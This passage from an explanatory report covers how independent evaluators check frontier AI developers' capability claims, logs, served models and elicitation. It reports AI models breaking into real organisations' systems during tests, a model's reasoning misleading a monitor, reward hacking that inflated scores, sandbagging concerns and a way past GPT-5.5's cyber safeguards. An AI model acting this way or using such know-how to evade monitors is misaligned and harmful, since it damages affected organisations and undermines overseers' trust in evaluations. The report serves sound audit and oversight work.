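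| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections. | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion. | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of. |

At AAL-1, the evaluator can only report that a particular test didn't find the ability. AAL-2 is a big improvement because the evaluator relies mainly on direct evidence and investigates whether the model might be sandbagging. But both levels assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving the evaluator.

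Higher levels also cost more. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimated $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

Charnock and colleagues propose a separate scale for access alone, with three levels:

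- AL1 is *black-box* access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model and read its answers, sometimes including its chain of thought. This allows basic checks and might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is *grey-box* access with substantial information. The evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and can elicit its abilities in a more targeted way. This might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
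- AL3 is *white-box* access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine all of the internals and train the model further, which probably allows the most accurate assessment. This might suit a step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result.

With AL1 access, a model failing a test is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. An evaluator with AL3 access can train the model on the task and see whether a hidden ability appears. If none does, the developer's claim is much stronger.

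The two scales overlap but don't match exactly. Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw word scores (logits) in black-box access at AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues count the closely related probabilities as grey-box. More importantly, access doesn't guarantee assurance. Someone who had every internal detail of a model but only three days to study it would have AL3 access but very little basis for a confident conclusion.

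### What the law requires

The law leaves most of these matters to negotiation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

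The code recognises three standards of appropriate access, and Charnock and colleagues believe that these correspond to their own three access levels. They match "best practice", which despite its name is the lowest standard, to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2, and "more innovative" processes to AL3. They expect the standards to change over time. If their interpretation is right, a developer could currently offer black-box access and accurately describe it as best practice, even though it would leave the evaluator unable to rule out very much.

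California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Brundage and colleagues find that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover the risks of deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). An evaluator's right to see a particular log or publish a particular finding usually comes from its agreement with the developer, because a pledge like this doesn't grant either right by itself.

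### Embedded evaluators and the terms they work under

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo proposes *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company with the same level of access as employees. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about timing still holds.

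Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail.

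The table compares these terms with those of two earlier METR projects from 2026: its review of Anthropic's February report and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Engagement | Access | Could the developer block publication? | What could it redact? | Could the evaluator disclose redactions? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
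| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Internal documents, survey questions and written answers | Yes, Anthropic had a general veto | Sensitive information (it redacted nothing) | Yes | None |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Each company's best internal models, raw chain of thought, and data on internal use and monitoring | No, but a company could leave silently before approving the release of its information | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, though METR noted only those highly relevant to its conclusions | None |
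| METR inside Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Employee-like access, a private version of the risk report and staff interviews | No | Non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | None, but free tokens |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents for six weeks | No general veto, but no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | None, but OpenAI pays for computing and equipment |

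The most obvious improvement is the loss of the developer's veto over publication. In spring 2026 Anthropic could have stopped METR's review entirely, although it didn't, and in June OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that by October METR could publish its findings on Anthropic without a veto. A veto does harm even if nobody uses it, because the evaluator writes the report knowing that the developer can block it.

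Companies in METR's four-company project had a weaker form of the same power, because they could leave silently. Any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and a company with embarrassing evidence would have had the most reason to do so. METR acknowledged this, and added that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. That is a reasonable editorial choice, but readers can't judge it for themselves.

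Redactions can also leave readers without much of the evidence for a conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its study of the company's rate of progress. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers know that they are taking much of the conclusion on trust. Otherwise, they would have had no reason to think any evidence was missing.

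An evaluator can also ask to judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted original and assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, but as a safeguard, its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public still won't learn of the worst behaviour if it appears only in one of those models.

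None of the evaluators in the table took a fee. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant number of free tokens. Taking no fee removes the most direct financial pressure on an evaluator, but it may not be enough to make the evaluator independent.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce doesn't consider its access comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers the promise unfulfilled. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access.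 Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Evaluators should ask for this right whatever their level of access, because it lets them tell readers about limits on the audit's scope that the developer might prefer to leave vague.

### Talking to the developer's staff

An evaluator often learns things from talking to employees that the documents leave out, for example that a test kept crashing or that the team ran out of time to try a better harness. This works only if employees know what they are allowed to tell an outsider.

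Suppose a developer fires a researcher who told an evaluator about a failed test. The developer might say the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, and the researcher might reply that talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

Outsiders couldn't tell which account was right without knowing what the researcher had shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have good reasons to restrict sensitive information even from an evaluator it has invited in. But whichever account was true, other employees who saw a colleague lose a job after talking to an evaluator would probably become more cautious, and the evaluator might never find out what they chose not to mention.

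It would help if the auditor and developer agreed in writing which subjects the developer's staff may discuss, through which channels, and whether a manager will be present. The agreement should also protect employees who answer in good faith but disclose more than it allows.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's unwelcome remark out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence for it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

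## Checking the model, logs and data that the developer supplies

However much access an evaluator negotiates, the developer will have produced most of the evidence, such as a model behind an interface, a folder of logs or a spreadsheet of scores. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of all information that a company produces, or to test the controls over both, as they do for estimates.

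Accuracy and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. An auditor checks that a stock list is accurate by picking items from the list and looking for them in the warehouse, and checks that it is complete by picking items in the warehouse and looking for them on the list. Checking more listed items won't reveal any that the list leaves out. Completeness matters especially for a claim that a model can't do something, because a few successes missing from the records could overturn it.

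An auditor can't establish either property from the company's statements alone. PCAOB guidance treats management's written statements as part of the evidence, but not as a substitute for the auditor's own procedures. Under AS 1105, asking staff is also not enough by itself to support a conclusion.

An evaluator can at least ask what evidence supports a statement. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR gave Anthropic its assurance checklist early on, then followed up on particular answers, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. Anthropic replied in writing and in calls, and also shared the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below Anthropic's autonomy threshold. Documents like these are probably better evidence than the replies, because they existed before METR asked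 for them.

### Is it the model that people use?

The evaluator should start by recording the checkpoint, system prompt, safeguards, reasoning budget and date of its tests. The developer should record the same details for the model in use, and the evaluator should look into every difference.

Some differences are deliberate. Developers often switch off safeguards for capability tests to find out what the model could do without them. In the tests covered by Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the Claude models ran without the classifiers (programs that detect misuse) that protect the public version. They kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes uses. An evaluator who is told only that the safeguards were off can't tell whether the model kept its safety training. This matters because a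 model with that training may refuse a task that it could do.

Other differences are hard to see from outside. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a classifier that would look for people using Claude Fable to develop frontier language models and silently degrade the model's behaviour for them. Until Anthropic made the intervention visible, an evaluator who measured Fable's ability to do AI research through the publicly available service might have triggered the classifier and mistaken the degraded answers for the model's best.

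An auditor can send both versions the same prompts and compare the answers, but identical copies of one model can also give different answers. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different outputs for one prompt in 1,000 runs, although the researchers had set it always to pick the most likely next token. A different system prompt also changes the answers. According to *AgentProv* (2026), tests that compare text can therefore wrongly indicate that an honest provider has swapped the model.

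A verifier who holds a trusted copy of the model can do much better. *DiFR* compares each token of the provider's output with what the trusted copy would have produced from the same random seed. This detects 4-bit quantization, a way of compressing the model's weights, almost perfectly within 300 tokens. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how to reproduce the chips' rounding exactly in software, which could make even a tiny discrepancy suspicious.

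These methods might suit an embedded evaluator, who may be able to run the trusted copy on the developer's machines. Evaluators outside the company usually can't get the weights. Either way, someone still has to confirm that the trusted copy is the checkpoint the evaluator tested.

Some related methods compare the model's internal activations instead. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked and then run it through the model to obtain matching activations. A match therefore doesn't show that the model wrote the text.

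### Proving which model produced an output

Ideally, an evaluator could check which model is running without seeing its weights. The workshop account *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also have a reason to want this, because it would help them detect insiders who tamper with a model in use.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. It works in two steps:

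1. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that binds it to one exact set of weights.
2. For each response, the provider produces a proof that the committed model generated it. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

If a developer supplied proofs for the model's responses both in the evaluator's tests and on the public service, the evaluator could confirm that the same weights produced them.

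FlashProve is already fairly practical for short texts. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve proved responses from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Making the proofs took roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Proving every response would take far too much computing, but an evaluator could ask for proofs of a few responses, chosen at random after the provider had sent them.

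The length limit is a bigger obstacle. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the maximum context as 1,024 tokens per request. An agent that works for hours on a hacking task needs far more context than that, so FlashProve can't yet cover many of the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

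The model in the proof may also differ slightly from the one that runs. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in integers, while real services use floating-point numbers and round differently. The two can diverge on long texts, and then an honest provider can't produce a proof. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

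Song, an independent researcher, proposes a system that checks random samples of the calculation the service performed and also covers hidden system prompts. But at the default settings, a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering this tolerance to 10% makes the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by serving a cheaper model, which changes nearly every step of the calculation. A developer who wanted a model to look weak might need to alter only a few crucial tokens, and Song explicitly says the system doesn't cover such small changes. It also doesn't protect against a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning.

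Matching weights don't guarantee matching safeguards either, because a classifier that blocks dangerous requests is often a separate model. Song notes that a provider would have to make a separate commitment to cover the classifier. No proof of this type shows whether the test drew out the model's full ability.

Another approach, *confidential computing*, uses chips that run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes it as a way for evaluators to study a model's internal calculations without seeing the raw weights. According to the proposal, the hardware is ready, but somebody still has to build and test the software for evaluators. As Song points out, everyone also has to trust the chip's maker, including its secret keys, its firmware and its protection against leaks. That may still be an improvement,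 since the chipmaker probably has less of a stake in whether a particular model crosses a threshold.

Even perfect proofs would authenticate only the responses that the developer hands over. They can't reveal the ones it leaves out.

### Are the logs complete?

Anthropic ran into this problem while investigating its own models. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic published its findings on July 30.

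The count of 141,006 runs was incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI decides where to look, and the search missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later explained that staff noticed this in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. When they scanned the missing set, they found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real targets. It dated from January, about three months before the earliest incident in the July report.

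Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs from training environments. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

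There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It started the review voluntarily and disclosed both the fourth incident and its own mistake. But an evaluator who had received the 141,006 transcripts in July and read every one without error would still have confirmed the wrong total. The selection depended on which tests Anthropic believed could reach the internet, and a similar mistaken belief had led to the incidents.

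Anthropic found the gap only because somebody needed the transcripts for another purpose. An evaluator can look for such gaps deliberately, by comparing the logs with records that people keep for other reasons:

- The number of tasks multiplied by the number of attempts gives the number of logs that should exist.
- Computing bills and job schedules may show runs for which nobody saved a transcript.
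- Outside partners may have their own logs. The same partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so its records would have been a natural place to look.
- The evaluator can start a few runs without telling the staff who compile the logs, and see whether those runs turn up.

The larger search is much more reassuring than the original, but finding the four known incidents again is only a weak test of it. A search with an 80% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 41% of the time. The search's designers also knew what those four looked like.

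Nobody outside the company can read 481 million transcripts, so at this scale an evaluator will mostly have to test the developer's controls, which is the alternative in AS 1105. It might check whether the system saves every run automatically, who can delete one, and whether a deletion leaves a trace. METR's agreement to investigate the incidents also gives it access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, which should help it look for further gaps.

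### Choosing the sample and recomputing the score

Once the evaluator has reason to trust the list of runs, it can decide which ones to read. PCAOB rules allow an auditor to test every item, pick specific items or take a sample, but the auditor can't project results from hand-picked items to the rest. If a developer picks fifty typical transcripts, the evaluator learns what those transcripts look like but not how often the model succeeded or cheated across all the runs.

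It is better for the developer to commit to the full list of runs first, ideally with a cryptographic hash of each file, which would change if anyone edited the file. The evaluator then picks runs from the list at random and asks for them. If the developer can't produce some of them, the evaluator should treat the missing runs as possible evidence against the claim until it knows why they are missing.

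Random samples work well for common events but are much less useful for rare ones. If an evaluator reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no cheating, it can be about 95% confident that the model cheated in fewer than 1% of runs. But Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of them. The evaluator would have had to read around 55,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A targeted search, such as one for connections to public addresses, would find such cases far more efficiently, but it wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how often they occur.

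To check a reported score, the evaluator should work from the raw transcripts. AS 1105 distinguishes *recalculation*, which means checking the arithmetic, from *reperformance*, which means independently repeating the procedure. For a test score, recalculation means adding up the developer's pass marks, and reperformance means grading the transcripts again. Both are worth doing, because recalculation doesn't catch transcripts that the developer graded incorrectly.

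The evaluator should pay particular attention to runs that the developer excluded. Suppose a developer reports 24 successes in 200 runs, or 12%, but the folder contains 230 transcripts. The developer explains that it dropped 30 runs that crashed. Dropping a run is reasonable if the crash stopped the model from finishing. But if the evaluator finds that the model had already solved the task in 12 of them, the corrected score is 36 out of 212, or 17%. This error can happen without bad faith, for example if a script drops every run with an error message.

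When two pieces of evidence conflict, AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. A small unexplained difference may therefore deserve more attention than a large one with a known cause, because its unknown cause could also affect every other score from that system.

### Letting the developer's model read the evidence

An evaluator with thousands of long transcripts will probably need an AI model to grade or search them. The developer's own model is often the most convenient choice, and the developer may not allow the evaluator to run any other model on confidential logs. But that grader may make the same mistakes as the model that took the test.

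The worst incident that Anthropic investigated shows how this might happen. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later checked whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They caught the others but missed this one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

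Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they reported that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. They later wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based solely on the model's statements. So having people read the transcripts isn't a complete solution, because the same persuasive reasoning can mislead them.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the original's tool outputs one at a time, without what came before. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real. This suggests that a grader should judge the actions and outputs alone before it reads the reasoning. It also suggests that the original's mistake came partly from the context, in which case another company's model might make it too.

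One incident can't show how often a developer's model misses something that another company's model would catch. But models from the same developer probably share much of their training, so their errors are likely to be related.

An evaluator can check the grader by having people grade a random sample without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include both transcripts that the grader cleared and ones it flagged. A few hundred transcripts may be enough to check a capability score, but they won't be enough for rare incidents. Even if people had reread a random 3,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed and found nothing it had missed, Claude could still have missed a problem in as many as one in 1,000, or about 9,200 transcripts. A better test for rare events is to take known incidents, change the details, mix them in with ordinary transcripts and count how many the grader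 finds.

A second model from another company can help estimate how many cases of cheating both models missed. Suppose the developer's model finds 40 genuine cases, the other model finds 30, and 24 cases are on both lists. The second model found 24 of the first model's 40, or 60%. If it did equally well on the cases that the first model missed, its 30 cases are 60% of the total, which is therefore about 50. The two lists contain 46 different cases, so about four remain undiscovered. If some cases are hard for both models to find, this estimate is too low.

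A developer may reasonably refuse to send confidential logs to a competitor. The evaluator could instead run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on the developer's computers. It may be less capable than the developer's best model, but it can still flag transcripts for a person to read. That person should focus on the transcripts where the two models disagree, and shouldn't know which model gave which verdict.

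## Testing the developer's elicitation

After confirming that the logs are complete and the score is calculated correctly, the evaluator must still check whether the developer's test was adequate to show what the model can do. Auditors would call this testing how management made the estimate. The assumptions behind a capability score are mostly settings the developer chose, such as the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.

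### What was the test for?

The right settings depend on the claim. The playbook that OpenAI published in May 2026 separates three kinds:

- *Capability under strong elicitation.* The model can do tasks of a given type when the tester uses the strongest setup that a capable user reasonably would.
- *Controlled comparison.* One system outperforms another under the same conditions. The tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed.
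- *Safeguard robustness.* The safeguards withstand a particular kind of attacker. The tester should mount the strongest attack that such an attacker could.

A claim that a model is below a capability threshold needs strong elicitation, so the evaluator should check that the developer isn't basing the claim on a score from a controlled comparison. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this limit and its simple harness understate what models can do, but without the limit the models succeed so often that it couldn't calculate time horizons. This method is sensible for comparing models, but it would be misleading to quote the result as the most a model can do.

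The results of safeguard tests also depend on the harness. According to OpenAI, AISI's testers found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, then used Codex to build a tool that reapplied it on every turn. A tester who only typed prompts might have underestimated the attack. OpenAI also warns against the opposite mistake of giving testers a larger budget than any realistic attacker would have.

### The procedure

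The evaluator can test the developer's elicitation in five steps:

1. Walk through the setup, by following a few tasks from the first prompt to the final score.
2. Rerun a random sample of tasks with exactly the developer's settings.
3. List the assumptions, including default settings that nobody chose deliberately.
4. Change the assumptions that could overturn the claim, one at a time and then together.
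5. Check whether the score has leveled off as the budget grows.

The walkthrough requires whole transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests which report only pass or fail aren't credible, partly because a limitation of the harness can look like a limitation of the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used log analysis to find a major bug in one benchmark's harness, which rerunning the test would have reproduced, and dropped that harness from its analysis.

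The evaluator can compare the developer's elicitation with the routine in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first chooses and adjusts the harness on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Separate sets matter because a developer who tunes the harness on the test tasks will get an inflated score. After the runs, METR checks for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

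An evaluator can use the transcripts of failed attempts to choose which assumptions to change. Suppose a developer claims that its model solves fewer than 20% of 200 hacking tasks, and reports 24 successes, or 12%. Another 16 successes would refute the claim. The evaluator reads the 176 failed transcripts and finds that the model ran out of tokens while still working in 60, refused in 22, crashed in 9, and gave up or submitted a wrong answer in 85. The crashes can't overturn the claim by themselves, because solving all 9 tasks would bring the total to only 33. The token limit and the refusals each could, so the evaluator should start with those. The other 85 failures might also matter, but it is harder to tell from a transcript whether a better harness would have helped.

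The evaluator reruns the 60 unfinished tasks with four times the budget, and the model solves 14. A version of the model that doesn't refuse solves 5 of the 22 refused tasks. The total is now 43, or 21.5%, which is above the claim's 20% threshold. Luck alone would have raised the total, though, because the evaluator reran only tasks the model had failed. The evaluator therefore reruns the 60 tasks at the old budget too, and the model solves 3. The larger budget then accounts for about 11 of the 14 successes, and the corrected total is about 40, or 20%. The evaluator can't say that the model is above the threshold, but the developer's 12% no longer supports the claim that it is below.

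### Harness and tools

A weak harness usually lowers the score, sometimes by a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same general-assistant questions in three harnesses. The first was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The third required the model to write a plan before using any tools.

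On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by only about 6. Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, gained the most from the structured harnesses on those questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. No harness was best for every model. The developer therefore can't assume that a harness it tuned for its last model is still good enough.

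The figure of 28 points leaves out runs that failed because of a known software defect. When Starace counted them as wrong answers, the gap shrank to 14 points, because the defect mainly affected the structured harnesses. Someone who looked only at the scores would have greatly underestimated how much those harnesses helped Opus. ReAct also came with a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so the tools may explain some of the gap.

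A bad harness may show up in a transcript as a model that forgets what it found an hour ago, repeats a failed command or misreads a tool's output. OpenAI saw similar problems when it tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it made public in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that on hacking tasks, the model misjudged time limits, struggled with the format of tool calls and abandoned promising approaches too early. They attributed most failures to the model's general weakness as an agent. That may be right, but a harness that explained its time limits better might have prevented some of them. The evaluator can find out by clarifying that explanation and running the task again.

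A missing tool also lowers the score, and the transcript may show the model looking for a program that nobody installed or spending its budget on writing a replacement. Internet access can raise the score unfairly if the model finds a published solution. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser for its hacking tasks but blocked the sites that contained solutions. Browsing mattered little there because the model didn't try it 74% of the time, and it helped only 4% of the time. In biology, however, OpenAI had found that browsing improved scores substantially. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a setting that made little difference in one field will make little difference in another.

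### Budget and retries

A small budget lowers the score, especially on long tasks. OpenAI cites an AISI evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. (AISI used the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.)

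The effect is so large because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for a dangerous-capability threshold. In the transcripts, the run may stop mid-step, or the model may rush to submit something as the limit approaches.

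To see whether the score has leveled off, the evaluator can plot it against the token budget. METR (2026) does this with completed runs, so no new ones are needed. At each number of tokens, it counts every run that hadn't finished by then as a failure. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness with 8 million tokens, the curve hadn't clearly flattened. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed, which was much better evidence than extrapolating the first curve would have been.

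Even a flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help in that harness. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated attacks when the harness used *compaction*, which preserves important information from earlier in a long run. Without it, the model may lose track of its work and waste the extra tokens, so its score levels off well below what it could achieve. A flat curve for last year's model is also weak evidence about newer models, because AISI finds that newer models make better use of large budgets. But scores on some tests do level off early. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model reached its limit within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

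If the score is still rising when the evaluator runs out of money, it is only a lower bound, and a lower bound of 12% can't establish that the model's score would stay below 20%. The developer would need some other reason to think that the curve flattens before reaching 20%.

Allowing only one attempt similarly lowers the score. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12. If the transcripts show the model getting stuck at a different point each time, it can probably do every step but rarely manages all of them in one run.

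The number of attempts to allow depends on the attacker described in the claim. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. Retries also help less when the user can't tell which attempt worked. A novice with 12 laboratory protocols, 11 of them wrong, may be no better off. Where success is easy to recognise, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. At $20 an attempt and a 5% success rate, that would be $400, which many attackers could afford.

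### Refusals and further training

Refusals can hide nearly all of a model's ability. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on a set of long questions about creating biological threats, on which experts score about 20%. The released model scored roughly zero because it always refused. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to be better at biology, it outscored the experts.

Outright refusals are easy to find in transcripts. Vague answers and steps left out without saying so are harder to spot, because the grader just marks the answer wrong. The evaluator should therefore ask for results from a version trained not to refuse, and ask whether that training damaged the model's other abilities. Wallace and colleagues checked this with a general science test and found that the model's ability could survive the training.

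If an attacker could train the model further, a test without such training underestimates what the attacker could do with it. This applies most clearly to models with public weights, but also to those that a developer lets customers fine-tune. One sign that training would help is a mistake in the transcripts that the model repeats across runs and could probably learn to avoid, such as a badly formed command. The gain is hard to predict. OpenAI's extra training improved gpt-oss substantially in biology, but the gain in hacking was within the margin of error. Training can also inflate a score if it includes the test tasks, so OpenAI didn't report the hacking-trained model's results on the challenges it had trained on.

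### Scoring and cheating

Scoring errors can make the estimate too high or too low. METR once found that its scoring code was rejecting some correct answers because they contained an extra space or line break. It found the problem by reading transcripts from tasks on which one harness did much worse than another. This is an efficient way to find such errors, which show up as failed runs that contain the right answer.

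Cheating, or *reward hacking*, raises a model's score. GPT-5.4 at first seemed to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers at METR then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and correcting for those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run before METR changes a score.

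OpenAI asks evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those exclusions. This matters because the usual correction, counting a cheating run as a failure, favours the developer. It assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, but a model that found a shortcut may never have tried to solve the task any other way. The convention is reasonable for comparing models, but closing the loophole and running the task again would be better for supporting a claim that a model is below a threshold.

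Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated is not a good substitute. When METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so a clearer instruction might recover some of the lost data. If the threshold concerns hacking, some of the cheating may itself be evidence of that ability, as when a model breaks into the test system to read the answers instead of solving the task.

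### Codex as a common floor

OpenAI asks evaluators to run a baseline in Codex and offers guidance on elicitation, which could prevent some of these faults in outside tests. Otherwise, an evaluator with a week might spend most of it getting a basic harness to run. The command-line version of Codex is open source, so evaluators can also read its code.

The main objection to a common floor is that everyone who uses it can miss the same abilities. If Codex handles some kind of task badly, OpenAI and all the evaluators who rely on Codex will miss the model's ability at that task, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI's guidance can have the same effect, even in good faith, because its staff can pass on only the techniques they know.

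Codex isn't clearly a harness that sets a high floor for elicitation, either. In February 2026, METR tested it against Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions and picks the best. When METR resampled the GPT-5 results many times to allow for chance, Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of the samples, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The transcripts show that GPT-5 ended many runs by offering to do more work for a user who didn't exist, which may explain the result. METR points out that people mostly use Codex interactively, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. METR's adaptation of Codex was also somewhat rough, and a model trained specifically for Codex might have done better.

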